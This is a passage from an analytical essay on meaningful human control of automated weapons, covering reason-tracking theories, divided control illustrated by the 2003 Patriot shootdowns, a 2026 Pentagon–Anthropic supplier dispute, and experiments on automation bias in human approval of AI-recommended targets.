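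The battery's commander could face a similar choice. Intercepting a missile over the town would drop debris on houses, while letting it through would destroy a fuel depot with workers inside. A system that tracks reasons can rule out clearly unacceptable options, but a person still has to choose among the rest, either at the time or by setting a policy beforehand. Kozlovski cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks people in this position can create a reason to choose an option by committing themselves to it. Software that decided using weights an engineer had made up would hide the fact that anyone had made a choice.

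### Near and distant reasons

The people behind a system usually have many reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, order these reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. When a car steers right, the driver's intention to steer right is very close, or proximal. The driver's plan to go home is more distant, or distal, and the goal of being well rested for work the next day is more distal still. The laws and values of a society are the most distal. Distal reasons are usually more complex than proximal ones and usually come earlier. Only their order matters, so the scale is the same for a vehicle on Mars that obeys a driver on Earth after a 14-minute delay.

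Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry. The car responded to proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had braked. But the driver also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not respond to that. Its sensors did not recognise the lorry, and it could not check whether the driver was ready to take over and, if not, stop at the roadside. They conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control, if it makes the system more responsive to people's wider plans.

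To handle conflicts, they suggest a simple pair of rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

They illustrate the rules with two fictional drivers. Lucy insists on driving by hand through thick fog. Her car allows this until she nears a wreck she hasn't seen, then swerves around it because her plan to get home safely takes priority over her intention to keep going straight. John reaches the same wreck on autopilot and wants to drive on without helping. His car disables the wheel and pedals and pulls over because the legal duty to help is more distal than his plan to go home.

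A battery that followed these rules would block an operator who tried to fire at an airliner, since the commander's plan to spare airliners is more distal than the operator's intention to launch. But the rules could also work against an operator who wanted to hold fire, because a more distal reason is not always more important morally. Suppose the commander has ordered the crew to clear the sector, and the operator recognises a passenger aircraft and cancels the launch. The battery would override the operator unless its designers had built in an even more distal reason, such as the law's protection of civilians, in a form that covered this case.

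Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that other rules are possible and that people may reasonably disagree about which reasons a system should track. A safer rule for weapons would treat firing and holding fire differently. Any relevant person's reason to hold fire, near or distant, would be enough to stop a launch. But a battery that holds fire too readily will let some bombers through, and they also kill civilians.

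Kozlovski objects that the scale requires a precise value for each reason, even though many reasons can't be measured in a common unit. This is not quite fair, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by closeness and do not weigh them. But this means the scale doesn't help when two equally distant reasons conflict, as with the houses and the fuel depot.

### The thermostat objection

Wood thinks that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven provide a solid philosophical basis for meaningful human control, but he rejects tracking as a condition. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72°F before a visit from a colleague with a medical condition, who may fall ill if the room is too cold. This risk gives him a moral reason to raise the temperature. He still controls the thermostat, although it has no information about this reason.

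Because a simple thermostat may seem too unlike an autonomous weapon, Wood also imagines a smart one that senses how warm he feels and learns to adjust the room. On the day of the visit he is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office and his colleague suffers. Wood says that he controls this thermostat too, even if he can change its settings only early in the morning. In his view, he failed in his duty to his colleague, perhaps because he is forgetful, but did not lose control. He adds, much as Roorda does, that international law does not require weapons to have this ability.

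The objection succeeds against the idea that a device must itself respond to its user's moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can be read this way because they complain that autonomous weapons cannot track the reasoning that international law requires. But they apply the tracking condition to the operators and the machine together, and Wood and his thermostat together do respond to reasons, since the room would have been warm if he had remembered his colleague. His example shows that control is different from good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already accept this, since they think a weapon can be under meaningful human control during an unlawful attack.

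Suppose instead that Wood's colleague phones at noon to say that she is coming that afternoon. Wood now knows he has a reason to heat the room and wants to act on it, but he can't change the thermostat until the next morning. The room is still cold, but no longer because he forgot. He chose the settings, but he does not control the temperature during her visit. A commander who switches on automatic mode at dawn, and learns at noon that an airliner has diverted toward the port, is in the same position if nobody can switch the battery off.

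Wood could answer that the commander should have allowed for diversions, but this gets harder the longer automatic mode runs. Tracking therefore remains a plausible condition for people and machines together, as long as it specifies how late a new reason can arise and still affect the outcome. Without that limit, almost any weapon would satisfy the condition, because someone could always have decided not to use it.

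### Four design properties

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a system should have, intended to make the theory useful to engineers. Its examples are driverless cars and hiring software, but the properties also apply to a missile battery.

The system needs an explicit moral operational design domain. Carmakers already specify the conditions in which a car can drive itself, such as the type of road. A moral domain also specifies where and how the system ought to operate. A hammer, for example, can injure someone but ought to be used on nails. Developers must write the domain down and keep the machine inside it, for example with geofencing, which confines a vehicle to an area on a map. The battery's domain might be a closed sector between certain hours. Kozlovski notes that a domain can also exclude some reasons from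 the system's consideration, so that a car would take its passenger to a casino without evaluating that choice. The remaining reasons may still not determine what the system should do.

The second property is that people and machines have compatible representations of the task, their surroundings and each other's abilities. Without this, a driver and a car might each operate as if the other were in charge. At the battery, an operator might take the label "unknown" to mean "probably civilian", while the target-assignment software treats unknown tracks as targets during a mass attack.

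The third property is that people should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and responsibility only for tasks over which they have authority. An operator with eight seconds to judge each missile may have the authority to refuse a launch but not the ability to tell when to refuse. To satisfy this property, the army should give the operator more time or better information, or else less responsibility.

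Finally, the machine's actions and people's decisions should be linked in both directions. People who make morally significant decisions should know at the time that they are responsible for them, and investigators should be able to start from any outcome and easily find the decisions that led to it. For the threat library, this could mean recording who added each profile and why. This property mainly supports tracing, whereas compatible representations mainly support tracking.

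Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary for meaningful human control, but not sufficient even together. Each property is a matter of degree, and deciding how much is enough requires a qualitative analysis of the particular case. The properties are therefore a good checklist for a design team, but a regulator would find them a weak test because nearly any manufacturer could show that its system has each one to some degree.

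### Measuring tracking

A regulator would be better off with a measurement. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews progress in defence, driving and healthcare. He describes a numerical score for tracing, which he and his colleagues developed for automated driving, that estimates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. For tracking, he instead describes a taxonomy that he regards as a foundation for later measurement. He also proposes that a system should act in ways people find acceptable, including ways they have not spelled out, and that people should be able to contest its performance so that it improves. He considers it essential to test a system's components as well.

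A rough measure of tracking for a single task is the rate at which an operator overrules the software when there is good reason to, minus the rate when there isn't. The attentive operator, who overruled the software whenever it was wrong and never when it was right, scores 1. The bored operator, who overruled it equally often either way, scores 0, although both have the same ResQu score.

The reliability of such a score depends on the test cases. If testers never include an airliner with a failed transponder, identification software that relies on transponders can get a perfect score. Someone also has to decide what counts as a good reason, and Kozlovski's examples show that there may be no single right answer. A good score for one part of a weapon also doesn't apply to the other parts. For example, the operator can score 1 while the seeker, which determines what the missile finally hits,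 scores 0.

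## Controlling some subsystems but not others

At the coastal battery, the operator controls the firing switch, the library officer controls the threat library, and the developer controls the software that compares radar tracks with the library. Each may do their part well and for good reasons, but what the missile hits depends on all three parts together, and none of them controls the combination. The commander outranks the operator and the library officer but has no authority over the developer, and may not know how the software assigns a label.

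When does control over parts of a weapon amount to control over the weapon? If a component counts as critical whenever it can change which object the missile hits, there are three rules worth testing:

- Single controller: one person must control every critical component.
- Coverage: every critical component must have a controller, but different people may control different components.
- Integration: every critical component must have a controller, and someone must also understand how the components interact and be able to stop the weapon.

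### Why one person rarely controls everything

The single-controller rule would make it very clear who was responsible if, for example, the battery hit an airliner. But ordinary military practice is far from following this rule, as Merel Ekelhof's account of a bombing mission in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) illustrates.

An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a rainy, overcast night. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely civilian harm and a recommended mix of weapons. The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound, but typically doesn't see the target because of the clouds. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates using satellite signals. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence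 about the target or analyse whether the attack is legal, because intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander did that earlier.

Ekelhof thinks one could argue either way about whether this pilot has meaningful control, and that it may be the wrong question. She would ask instead whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical targeting decisions. In her view, control is distributed over many people at many stages, and some of the most important decisions, such as approving the target, are made before anyone considers which weapon to use. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, adds that targeting may involve hundreds of people working for months.

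If the attack on the compound was under human control, the single-controller rule is too strict. Defenders of the rule could insist that nobody has controlled an attack like this for decades, but then the rule would not help distinguish careful attacks from reckless ones. Following the rule could also make a weapon more dangerous, because an operator who could single-handedly add a profile to the threat library, lower the software's confidence threshold and fire would have nobody to catch a mistake.

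However, Ekelhof's account doesn't establish when distributed control is good enough. Her example is fairly easy, because the target is fixed and the risk to civilians is low. Control over a badly organised attack is also distributed over many people.

### When every part has a controller

The coverage rule allows this division of labour and requires only that every critical component have a controller. A hypothetical case shows why this requirement isn't enough.

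Suppose the battery's software gives every track a score and labels it hostile at 90 points or more. In one week, three people each make a sensible change. The developer releases an update that adds 20 points if an aircraft's transponder is silent, because cruise missiles don't carry transponders. The library officer learns that the enemy has begun dropping bombs from an old type of transport plane, and adds a profile that gives 50 points to any matching track. The commander expects a raid and lowers the threshold from 90 to 70.

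A relief flight then approaches in a plane of the same old type, with a broken transponder. It scores exactly 70.

| Changes in force | Score of the relief flight | Threshold | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's only | 20 | 90 | Not hostile |
| Library officer's only | 50 | 90 | Not hostile |
| Commander's only | 0 | 70 | Not hostile |
| Developer's and library officer's | 70 | 90 | Not hostile |
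| Developer's and commander's | 20 | 70 | Not hostile |
| Library officer's and commander's | 50 | 70 | Not hostile |
| All three | 70 | 70 | Hostile |

The operator sees the label and approves the launch. Every component had a controller who acted for a good reason. Each controller could have tested their change, alone or with one of the others, and found nothing wrong. Yet nobody decided that the battery should shoot at old transport planes with silent transponders, or knew that it now would.

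All three have the highest possible degree of responsibility by Chockler and Halpern's measure, because the plane would have been safe if any one of them had not intervened. People can therefore each make a full causal contribution to an outcome that none of them controls.

A defender of the coverage rule might reasonably say that the three controlled their parts badly, because they should have asked what the others were doing. But this adds a duty to understand the other components, which is most of what the integration rule requires. Conn and colleagues warn that an error in one linked component can have a domino effect on another, and that the cause is hard to find because the connections aren't always direct. The cause would be even harder to find here, because no component had an error.

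### The Tornado

The American Patriot system divides control in the same way as the imagined battery, using a radar and a computer to classify objects in the air. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience in air defence, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on 11 tracks. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two were friendly aircraft, which the units shot down.

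The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British board of inquiry's findings. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

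A second subsystem should have corrected the mistake. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio signal to an aircraft, which replies with a code. The Tornado didn't reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery could request an encrypted reply but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board believed the missing codes made the accident more likely.

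The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Nothing on the screen showed that the criteria were too broad or that a friendly aircraft's IFF had failed. The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, by which it means the battery was cut off from other units, not that the computer fired by itself.

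The crew could have waited, and the board found that the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

Nearly every part of this chain had someone in charge of it. Programmers set the criteria, engineers checked the IFF before take-off, planners routed returning aircraft without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries, and the crew held the firing switch. The case is less clear-cut than the invented relief flight because several of these people did their own jobs imperfectly, and a supporter of the coverage rule could rightly say that a working IFF would have been enough to save the Tornado. But nobody knew beforehand which part would fail, and the crew, who had one minute to decide whether to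 fire, could see the least of how the other parts were working.

### The F/A-18

According to Hawley, after Patriot shot down a Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check again before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone made it ready again.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared where its target should have been, its seeker switched on, searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan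 White.

Hawley's account of the relief flight describes almost exactly this problem. The launchers fire on their own only when they are ready and the system is in automatic mode. The standby order was meant to give people more control, but because the system was in automatic mode, the later order to make the launchers ready caused them to fire. The director controlled whether the launchers were ready, but either didn't know or didn't remember what automatic mode would make them do.

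The official account is different. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported on a summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. According to the summary, one battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

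Hawley's team read documents from the boards of inquiry, but he calls his later account a mostly personal story, and it differs from Central Command's version on what the director ordered. Central Command's version supports the coverage rule no better. In that version, three groups checked the same object, and their agreement looked like confirmation, though they may all have made the same mistake for the same reason. Adding controllers improves safety little if they depend on similar evidence.

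### Who got the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the pumps supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much water in the system. They had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. Yet early news coverage mostly blamed human error. Even the presidential commission contrasted human failures with equipment that was "sufficiently good", though it also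 described the systemic problems.

Elish's argument fits one part of the F/A-18 case. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged with hindsight. The director was the last person able to stop the missile, but did not write the software that produced the false track or design the automatic mode that gave people so few chances to intervene.

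The final outcomes fit her argument less well. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted over the F/A-18, according to The Washington Post. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the personnel responsible. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators in the Tornado case found no negligence by the crew and that nobody faced charges or discipline. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame", and the British board listed eight contributory factors.

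Sparing the crew was probably fair, but an accurate list of eight factors can still leave nobody answerable for the deaths. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operator training did not cover it. When control is divided among so many people, the last person in the chain may take the blame, as Elish fears, or no one may be held responsible.

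### Joining design to operations

Patriot's automatic mode made sense for a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. The mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where an object on the radar is unlikely to be a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, noted that in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

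Umbrello's (2021) *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* offers a theory of this kind of mismatch that distinguishes two levels of control. At the operational level, which Ekelhof describes, planners and commanders decide what a weapon is for and where it may be used. At the design level, engineers make the weapon respond to the reasons of the people behind it and keep its behaviour traceable to someone who understands it, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require.

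Umbrello argues that neither operational planning nor design is enough alone. Good planning doesn't help if the weapon is too opaque for the planners to know what they are choosing, and a well-designed weapon may do harm in a setting its designers never considered. He therefore wants the people who plan operations to join the design teams. He thinks even a fully autonomous weapon can be under meaningful human control if the two levels work together, because plans and design both constrain it.

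He also suggests how investigators could assign a failure to a level. They should look at the briefing if a weapon kills civilians within the area and numbers that planners had accepted, and at the design if it kills far more. The Tornado loss is harder to assign to one level, since the designers set the broad criteria and the planners chose the unsafe route, and the aircraft might have survived if either had been different.

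Putting planners on design teams would have helped with the criteria but not with the launchers, because commanders introduced the standby order during the war, less than two weeks before the F/A-18 was shot down. No design team could have discussed it years earlier. Umbrello himself concedes that operational control may be insufficient on the ground, where a weapon meets changing situations that nobody planned for, and he hopes that design can make up for it. The levels therefore have to stay connected for as long as people keep changing the settings.

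### What a team has to know

Work by Dutch and Australian researchers comes closer to saying who should know what. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) describe five patterns of control, each of which makes different demands on people:

- One person controls the machine in real time and needs an accurate understanding of the current situation.
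- Several people share real-time control. Each may understand only part of the situation, but the group must understand all of it.
- A person gives precise instructions beforehand, as with the Harpy drone, and must anticipate the situations the machine will meet.
- A person gives the machine a goal instead of precise instructions, and must also understand how it turns goals into actions.
- People and machines work as a team, which requires the people to have justified trust in the machines. Van Diggelen and colleagues think present technology is not ready for this.

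Their example of shared control is the Reaper drone, whose pilot and sensor operator sit side by side and are in contact with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Because the four can talk, information from the analyst can reach the pilot before a strike.

The coalition in Iraq shows why members of a group need to share what they know. People in the coalition separately knew that Tornados were coming home that night, that Patriot had misclassified tracks in tests, and that the battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived. Together they knew nearly everything, but the group didn't understand it because the knowledge stayed separate. Van Diggelen and colleagues account for this by defining shared awareness as the result of people collaborating and exchanging information. They also require the group's awareness to be complete, which is too strong if taken literally, since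 no team knows everything. A more realistic standard is that any fact that should change the decision reaches someone who can change it, in time.

They also warn that responsibility gets harder to assign as the number and variety of controllers grow. They want designers to have a compelling reason for choosing a complex pattern, both because of this problem and because such patterns need more sophisticated machines.

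### Testing the integration rule

At the coastal battery, the integration rule would require a systems officer who knows the combined effect of every change and can hold fire. Knowing all three changes, the officer could run the relief flight through the current software, see that it is labeled hostile, and block the launch or raise the threshold again. The integration rule differs from the single-controller rule because the systems officer doesn't have to write the software, maintain the library or fire the missile.

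The rule fails if one person understands the weapon and another can stop it, unless the two can reach each other in time. Suppose the developer discovers the danger while testing the update but can contact the battery only by email. The operator could stop the missile but sees only a hostile label and doesn't learn of the danger in time.

A more serious difficulty is that the interactions between settings may be too complex for anyone to understand. Twenty settings with two options each give more than a million combinations, which is too many to test. But the systems officer only has to know what the present configuration does. If the battery freezes its settings before an operation, it has only one configuration to test, and it must test again after any change. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that users need to understand how a system behaves, not the details of its neural networks, so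 the officer doesn't have to be a programmer. A network whose sensors and software change from minute to minute can't be frozen in this way, which is a good reason not to let it choose targets.

The power to stop a weapon can also keep it from firing when it is needed. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. It did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board preferred to give operators more oversight within the battery. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended operating Patriot manually and making "every effort" to avoid cutting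 batteries off from other units.

Hawley doubts that more oversight is easy to achieve, because people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. In his experience, the official requirement of "positive human control" often meant little more than having someone sit at the console. If an army appoints a systems officer without the training, time and information to do the job, it has only decided in advance who will be the "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The integration rule is the best of the three, but a system satisfies it only if the person who can stop the weapon would in practice notice a reason to do so.

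### Control from outside the chain of command

The battery's developer may work for a company that takes no orders from the commander. If the company can change the software after delivery, or has built limits into it, an outsider controls a critical component.

In 2026 this kind of control became the subject of a court dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. According to a court brief by Anthropic (2026), the Pentagon had made two designations under separate statutes, so the company challenged them in two courts.

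In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The other went to an appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic's side argued in a May hearing that the government could simply not buy the model if it found it unsuitable (*Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Bloomberg, 2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case ("Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case", The Next Web, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

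The court was deciding a procurement question, but its reasoning depends on a fact that also matters for human control, which is that a supplier able to influence a model has partial control over any system that relies on it. How much this threatens a commander's control depends on the kind of influence. Both sides know the terms of a contract that forbids fully autonomous weapons, so a commander can plan around them. If a supplier trains a model to refuse certain tasks, testers can look for the refusals before anyone depends on the model. A change to the model just before an operation is much worse, because everyone at the battery might be unaware that the software now labels some tracks differently. Even if the change was an improvement, the systems officer's understanding of the software would be out of date.

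Supplier influence can also protect people. A company that refuses to let its model select targets without human approval adds a check that the commander can't remove, which is useful if the commander is reckless. But the company can't see the battlefield, and its judgement about a whole category of uses may be wrong in a particular case.

Excluding the supplier wouldn't give the army full control either, because the model would keep what the supplier trained into it. The army would also lose access to the people who understand the model best. The army would do better to run a fixed version that the supplier can't alter remotely, and to accept an update only after testing it with the battery's current library and settings. The supplier would still decide whether to sell the model and on what terms, but it could no longer change what the battery shoots at without the systems officer knowing.

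## Human approval of AI-recommended targets

In the most common form of partial human control, software identifies a target and a person approves or refuses the attack. This lets a government say truthfully that a human decides on every strike, but how much control it gives depends on whether that person would notice a wrong target and stop the attack.

### What makes approval a real check

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend the demand for meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to decision-support software. They argue that its users must be in a position to judge whether the software's conclusions are true, form a well-informed opinion of its recommendations, estimate what an attack would do, and filter out bad advice. In practice this takes five things:

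- Time: the reviewer needs long enough to examine the evidence for a recommendation.
- Independent information: someone who sees only what the software saw can question its reasoning but can't discover that its data are wrong.
- Competence: the reviewer has to know what a lawful target looks like and how the software tends to fail.
- Authority: a refusal has to stop the attack, at least until someone else has looked at the evidence.
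- Freedom from penalty: the reviewer must not suffer for a reasonable refusal, even if the target later proves to have been genuine.

An army can easily break the last condition even if it has no rule against refusing a recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that operators who override a system will be blamed if the override goes wrong, while operators who accept a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Refusing is then riskier for the operator's career than accepting, even when refusing is safer for people near the target.

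All five conditions must be met at once. An hour of study doesn't help a reviewer whose only source of information is the software, and a good camera is no use if the commander ignores the reviewer's refusals. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked at least two of the conditions, since they had about a minute to decide and no wider picture of the airspace.

### How people respond to advice

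Most experiments on this subject have used civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to trust it. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore leave operators with the level of knowledge at which automation bias is greatest. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the study is weaker evidence about real experts.

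*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants in a simulation identified targets as enemy combatants or civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot then gave its opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, although the disagreement was random and therefore uninformative. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and participants trusted the most humanlike version only modestly more than the least humanlike one.

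Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say that *What is Human in Judgment?* provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

Participants learned to recognise aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified partly obscured pictures of ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as an AI or a human, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

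In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. These rates include the rounds in which the AI was right, which were about half of the total. When the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of civilians followed it, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

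These encouraging figures count only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one. They leave out anyone who had already made the same mistake as the software, so they don't show that cadets would catch 92% of wrong recommendations. In practice rounds, without time pressure, cadets classified 77% of aircraft correctly. If they did equally well in the easier test rounds, they would have agreed from the start with about 23 of every 100 wrong recommendations and switched to about 8 more, for a total of 31 errors. The same rough calculation for the civilians, who scored 52% in practice, gives 66 errors. Competence at the task therefore matters even more here than resistance to bad advice.

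Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. Judging by the number of trials, the calculation seems to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which participants already agreed with a correct recommendation and had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

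They suggest that military training helped the cadets but can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used chatbots, and the cadets may have differed from them even before joining the army. Neither group faced danger or had to answer to a superior who wanted results. Everyone also answered before seeing the advice. Operators of real targeting software often see the recommendation first, which Wood expects to shape their thinking. An army could copy the experiment by hiding the software's label until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, though each review would take longer.

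People often describe themselves as more sceptical of AI advice than their behaviour in experiments like Holbrook's suggests. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical military decisions, participants received moral advice from either a robot or a human. No one in the robot group reported following it blindly, and several wrote that a computer doesn't understand morality. These reports may well be accurate, since moral dilemmas invite more doubt than identifying an aircraft. But a person can also start from a machine's suggestion and adjust too little without noticing, and an interview or questionnaire is unlikely to reveal this.

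### How errors and scrutiny combine

Suppose software recommends 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and reviewers catch a fifth of the wrong ones. They refuse 2 and approve the other 8. If they also approve all 90 correct recommendations, about 8% of the attacks they authorise are on the wrong target. In general, if software makes *N* recommendations with an error rate of *e*, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, the number of wrong targets they approve is

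*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

The table uses invented figures to compare four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Recommendations | Wrong | Share caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak software, weak review | 100 | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Weak software, careful review | 100 | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Better software, weak review | 100 | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| Better software, weak review, more targets | 1,000 | 50 | 20% | 40 |

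Halving the software's error rate doesn't reduce the number of wrong targets approved if reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. This worry is realistic, since a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Speed adds to the problem. The software in the last row is more accurate than in the first, but an army that uses it to attack ten times as many targets approves five times as many wrong ones.

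Like the entropy measure of human contribution, the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of review quality. A reviewer who refuses 2 recommendations in 100 may be catching every error made by software that is 98% accurate, or a fifth of the errors made by software that is 90% accurate. During exercises, an army could estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they approve.

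Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more easily than others. Suppose 5 of the 10 wrong recommendations come from software that mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, and 5 come from an outdated database that lists a civilian building as a barracks. Reviewers with a clear photograph might catch 4 of the 5 lorry errors. If they check the buildings against the same database, they will catch none of the building errors, however long they take.

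### When there is no time to check

Amoroso and colleagues argue that short decision times can make human approval meaningless even where a person formally has the last word. They distinguish between time pressure caused by the situation and time pressure caused by commanders.

Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear early warning as an example. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and they doubt that faster detection by AI will leave leaders more of that time to think, as its supporters hope. Software can be very accurate on average and still be wrong about a particular alert, and acting on a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so people would have to verify each alert. Verification takes longer if the software can't explain its conclusion, and is harder still if it makes mistakes that no human would expect. Leaders would have less time than before if, for example, the software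 saved four minutes but verification took six.

Commanders can themselves leave reviewers too little time, as appears to have happened in Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza. According to anonymous sources quoted by the magazines +972 and Local Call, the software raised one targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Another said that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The magazines also reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

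Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the failure lay with the people who set the rules rather than with the reviewers, but approval would still be no better as a check.

If the reported pace of 20 seconds per target is roughly right, it was a choice. Reviewing 100 targets at that pace takes 33 minutes. Spending half an hour on each would take 50 hours, which ten people could do in five hours apiece. Amoroso and colleagues add several psychological reasons to expect hurried reviewers to favour the software's recommendations. People under pressure tend to stay close to the first answer they see, imitate superiors who approve quickly, and neglect information that isn't in front of them,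 which may include reasons against an attack that would take hours to find.

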